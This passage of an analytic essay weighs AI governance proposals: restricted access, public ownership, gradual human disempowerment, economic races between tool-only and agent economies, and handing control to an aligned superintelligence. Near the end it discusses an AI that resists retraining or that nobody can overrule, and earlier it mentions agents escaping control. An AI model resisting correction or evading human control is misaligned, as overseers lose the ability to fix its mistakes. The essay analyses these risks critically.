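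Restricting access works as long as only a large laboratory can build such a system. Once better algorithms let a small group train its own version, restricting the original no longer helps. Miotti expects governments would then need far more surveillance than they have now, which is one of his reasons for restricting access early. Restrictions also conflict with Aguirre's aim of giving powerful tools to biologists and chemists, since a system reserved for governments would reach few of them. A hosted service that screens requests is probably the best compromise, but for a question about liver damage, the screeners would have to judge the customer rather than the question.

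Much misuse doesn't require rare expertise. Aguirre expects more convincing scams, AIs that impersonate people, and content designed to hold a particular person's attention. He proposes laws against impersonation and labels for AI-generated material, but admits that society's failure to control social media so far "does not bode well".

Restricted release also leaves the strongest systems with governments, which have killed far more people than terrorists have.

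### Power without other people's cooperation

A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers, police officers and officials to go along with it. Suppose the plot requires 1,000 of them, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%.

If AI does the work of all but ten, the chance that no one refuses rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, and many coups succeed, so the true figures would be less extreme. But each job given to an obedient AI removes a person who could have refused. Likewise, a company that uses AI for all its work has no employees who could strike.

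ControlAI's answer is to develop the most advanced systems jointly, in GUARD, so that no single country or company owns them. This would make it harder for one government to dominate the others, but it would offer less protection to citizens whose own government turned the shared systems against them.

Aguirre suggests several forms of public ownership, including government development of AI under democratic oversight, nonprofit developers, and a public fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays dividends to everyone. But public ownership can itself concentrate power. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A thought that the American government might take over the AI companies, and that it already had the legal authority to do so.

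*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) explains that the protection such schemes offer depends on what citizens control. People who receive a basic income can influence the machines only by voting for the politicians who regulate the owners. A public fund also lets the state vote as a shareholder, and individual shares let citizens do so themselves. The most extreme scheme would give each citizen a switch that turns off some valuable machines, much as workers can now stop working. Trammell and Ho say the idea might sound cartoonish and would be very risky if done badly, but it is the only one of these schemes that still gives people leverage when the courts stop enforcing their rights, since a government whose AI police ignore judges can also ignore shareholders' votes.

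Aguirre also wants AI assistants to have a fiduciary duty to their users, meaning they must put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must with a client. Such an assistant would warn its user about an unfair contract even if its own maker had written it. If people could trust whoever certifies and updates these assistants, the assistants would help them in everyday dealings with companies and officials, but would not stop an army.

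Aguirre doubts that releasing powerful models to everyone would spread power, because free operating systems have not ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. He adds that open release would remove the protection against misuse. Proponents of controlled AI can't fully avoid the conflict between preventing misuse and spreading power, since keeping a dangerous system from terrorists gives more power to those who still have it.

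### Losing influence one job at a time

Terrorists and dictators intend the harm they do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could also lose control of their civilisation without any plot, and without any AI that seeks power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
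2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work and thought.
3. When machines take over this work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble spreads from one area to another, as when companies that have grown rich from automation lobby for laws that favour more of it.
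6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to secure even food and shelter.

A bank whose staff approve every loan could lose customers to a rival whose AI approves loans in seconds, and then automate too. Even though every AI involved would be doing what its owner asked, fewer people would earn wages, and the government would collect less tax from workers and more from automated companies.

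The argument relies heavily on the claim that governments look after people because they need them. Its best evidence comes from states that live on oil, which need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be less accountable to them. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI, argues from this comparison that governments must pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to. The paper overstates the case by including Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens have little political power, but most are not destitute. Their situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people can become richer while losing influence. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, but it was already a democracy when the oil was found.

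In a more hopeful comparison, Trammell and Ho note that nearly every developed country supports large groups whose labour employers don't value much, especially old people. This shows that support can outlast economic usefulness. But pensioners live among workers who pay taxes, vote and expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet tested whether the support would last if almost everyone depended on it.

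In Plan A's scenario, only about 8% of Americans do paid work by 2036–37. A citizens' dividend replaces wages and, according to Astral Codex Ten, rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. People would be richer than ever, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that such payments give the state economic power over its citizens just as citizens lose their economic power over the state. If a government threatened to stop the dividend in a region that protested, residents could not respond with a strike, because most would have no jobs.

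*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Plan A's citizens could still vote, so they would not fit this description as long as elections could change how governments used AI. But elections would have to provide nearly all the protection that people now also get from strikes, governments' need for taxes, and soldiers who refuse orders.

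Limiting AI to tools might prevent gradual disempowerment if the limits kept people necessary. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume that technology keeps improving without interruption, and a capability ceiling would interrupt that improvement. Employers and governments would still need people if AI stayed worse than them at much valuable work. But the proposed ceilings are probably too high to keep AI that limited. Miotti expects AI to automate most labour even without superintelligence, and Plan A deliberately lets it do so.

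Aguirre's rule that people must make the important decisions would preserve more jobs, but perhaps not enough. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If one lawyer with good tools can do the work of ten, and cheaper advice triples demand, a firm that employed ten lawyers needs only three. Those three may also sign drafts they have barely read, leaving the AI's judgement to shape the work. Limiting AI to tools would therefore slow gradual disempowerment without stopping it, and would leave the remaining influence with the people who kept their jobs.

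Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more people lose by obeying a limit, the harder they will try to get around it. They suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with the competition. Delegates might not solve the underlying problem, because if every shop has to automate or close, a shop owner's loyal delegate will advise automating. Slowing the process is still valuable if people use the time to secure shares and political rights while governments need their work.

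### Countries that free their agents

A society that keeps people in charge of decisions may also fall behind one that doesn't. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) simulated two kinds of economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive, while in "Agent World", AIs can replace them and multiply. Tool World grows by an average of 2.0% a year and Agent World by 5.8%, and by 2045 Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large.

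A few runs with explosive growth raise that average a lot. With the median growth rates, 2.0% and 4.6%, the ratio after 20 years is only

(1.046 / 1.020)²⁰ ≈ 1.7.

Sytsma's Tool World is also a poor match for Aguirre's proposal. It contains only narrow, specialised systems, which add just 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, whereas Aguirre would allow general systems at roughly human level. Agent World assumes that alignment has been solved, so its growth figures don't apply to a country whose agents escape control.

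Sytsma calculates that Tool World would be the better choice if its safety and other benefits over the 20 years were worth more than 1.2 to 2.8 times the economic output of 2025, depending on how risk-averse people are. That is a small cost for humanity as a whole to avoid a serious risk of extinction. But a country that restrains itself alone bears its full share of the cost and gets only part of the safety, because other countries' agents can still escape.

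The simulations offer some grounds for optimism about inspections. Economies in which agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce grow only slightly faster than Tool World, and the enormous gains appear when the share passes 90%. A government would therefore gain little from cheating on a small scale, and large-scale cheating would be easier to notice. But a government that did decide to cheat would have a strong incentive to push the share above 90%.

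Even countries that follow the same rules on AI can grow at different rates. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of America's economy to China's would have increased by a factor of (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about nine, enough for America to overpower China. Under Plan A, governments would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that they all monitor. This could work, but governments would have to share control of their economies as well as their AI research.

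Aguirre replies that superintelligence would absorb its owner's power rather than add to it, so the country that won the race would only be the first to fall under its power. He wants the United States to launch an "Apollo project" for secure, controllable AI instead. His argument is a good reason not to race to superintelligence, but it doesn't help a country whose rival gets rich from ordinary agents that obey orders. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the countries whose people have the least influence would then have the strongest economies. Proponents of tools have no good answer to this without an agreement that covers agents.

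### Whether an aligned superintelligence would be a better guardian

Some people conclude that humans should not keep final control indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten describes nuclear war, broken treaties and secret AI projects as problems of "misaligned humans doing bad things". That is why Plan A eventually gives aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons, while human leaders still make ordinary policy. A superintelligence with the right aims could guard against human wrongdoing more reliably, since it could detect a secret weapons programme and would refuse to help with a coup.

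The case for such a guardian gets stronger over long periods. Suppose human control brings a 0.5% chance of permanent catastrophe each year. Over a century, the risk is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Handing over control would be safer even if the handover had a 30% chance of catastrophe, as long as there was no risk afterwards. But the risk from 20 years of human control is only about 10%. If research during those years cut the handover risk from 30% to 5%, waiting would reduce the total risk to about 14%. So the argument supports an eventual handover much better than an early one.

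Handing control to a guardian superintelligence assumes that people can tell real alignment from a convincing imitation before they give up the power to correct mistakes. It also assumes that the right people choose the guardian's aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that whoever controls a superintelligence might use it to take over. A superintelligence aligned with a dictator would protect the dictatorship, perhaps forever.

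An aligned superintelligence would also have to arrive in time to protect people. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people still think at the same speed. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours. Some of the new dangers would appear before an aligned superintelligence did, and some solutions would work only if people adopted them before it arrived. For example, people can agree to share power much more easily while nobody knows who will end up with the most.

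Finally, people who want a guardian AI must accept that nobody could overrule it. Leaders would keep making policy only because the AI let them, which is hard to distinguish from a benevolent form of the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Developers could get some of the same protection earlier by training controlled AIs to refuse certain orders from anyone, as Microsoft's draft code proposes for weapons of mass destruction. But anyone who can correct an AI can also train it to stop refusing. An AI that resisted such retraining would protect better against a tyrant, but it would no longer be corrigible. Governments could keep the AI correctable and make abuse harder by requiring several independent institutions to approve any change to its refusals, though this would protect people only as long as those institutions stayed independent.
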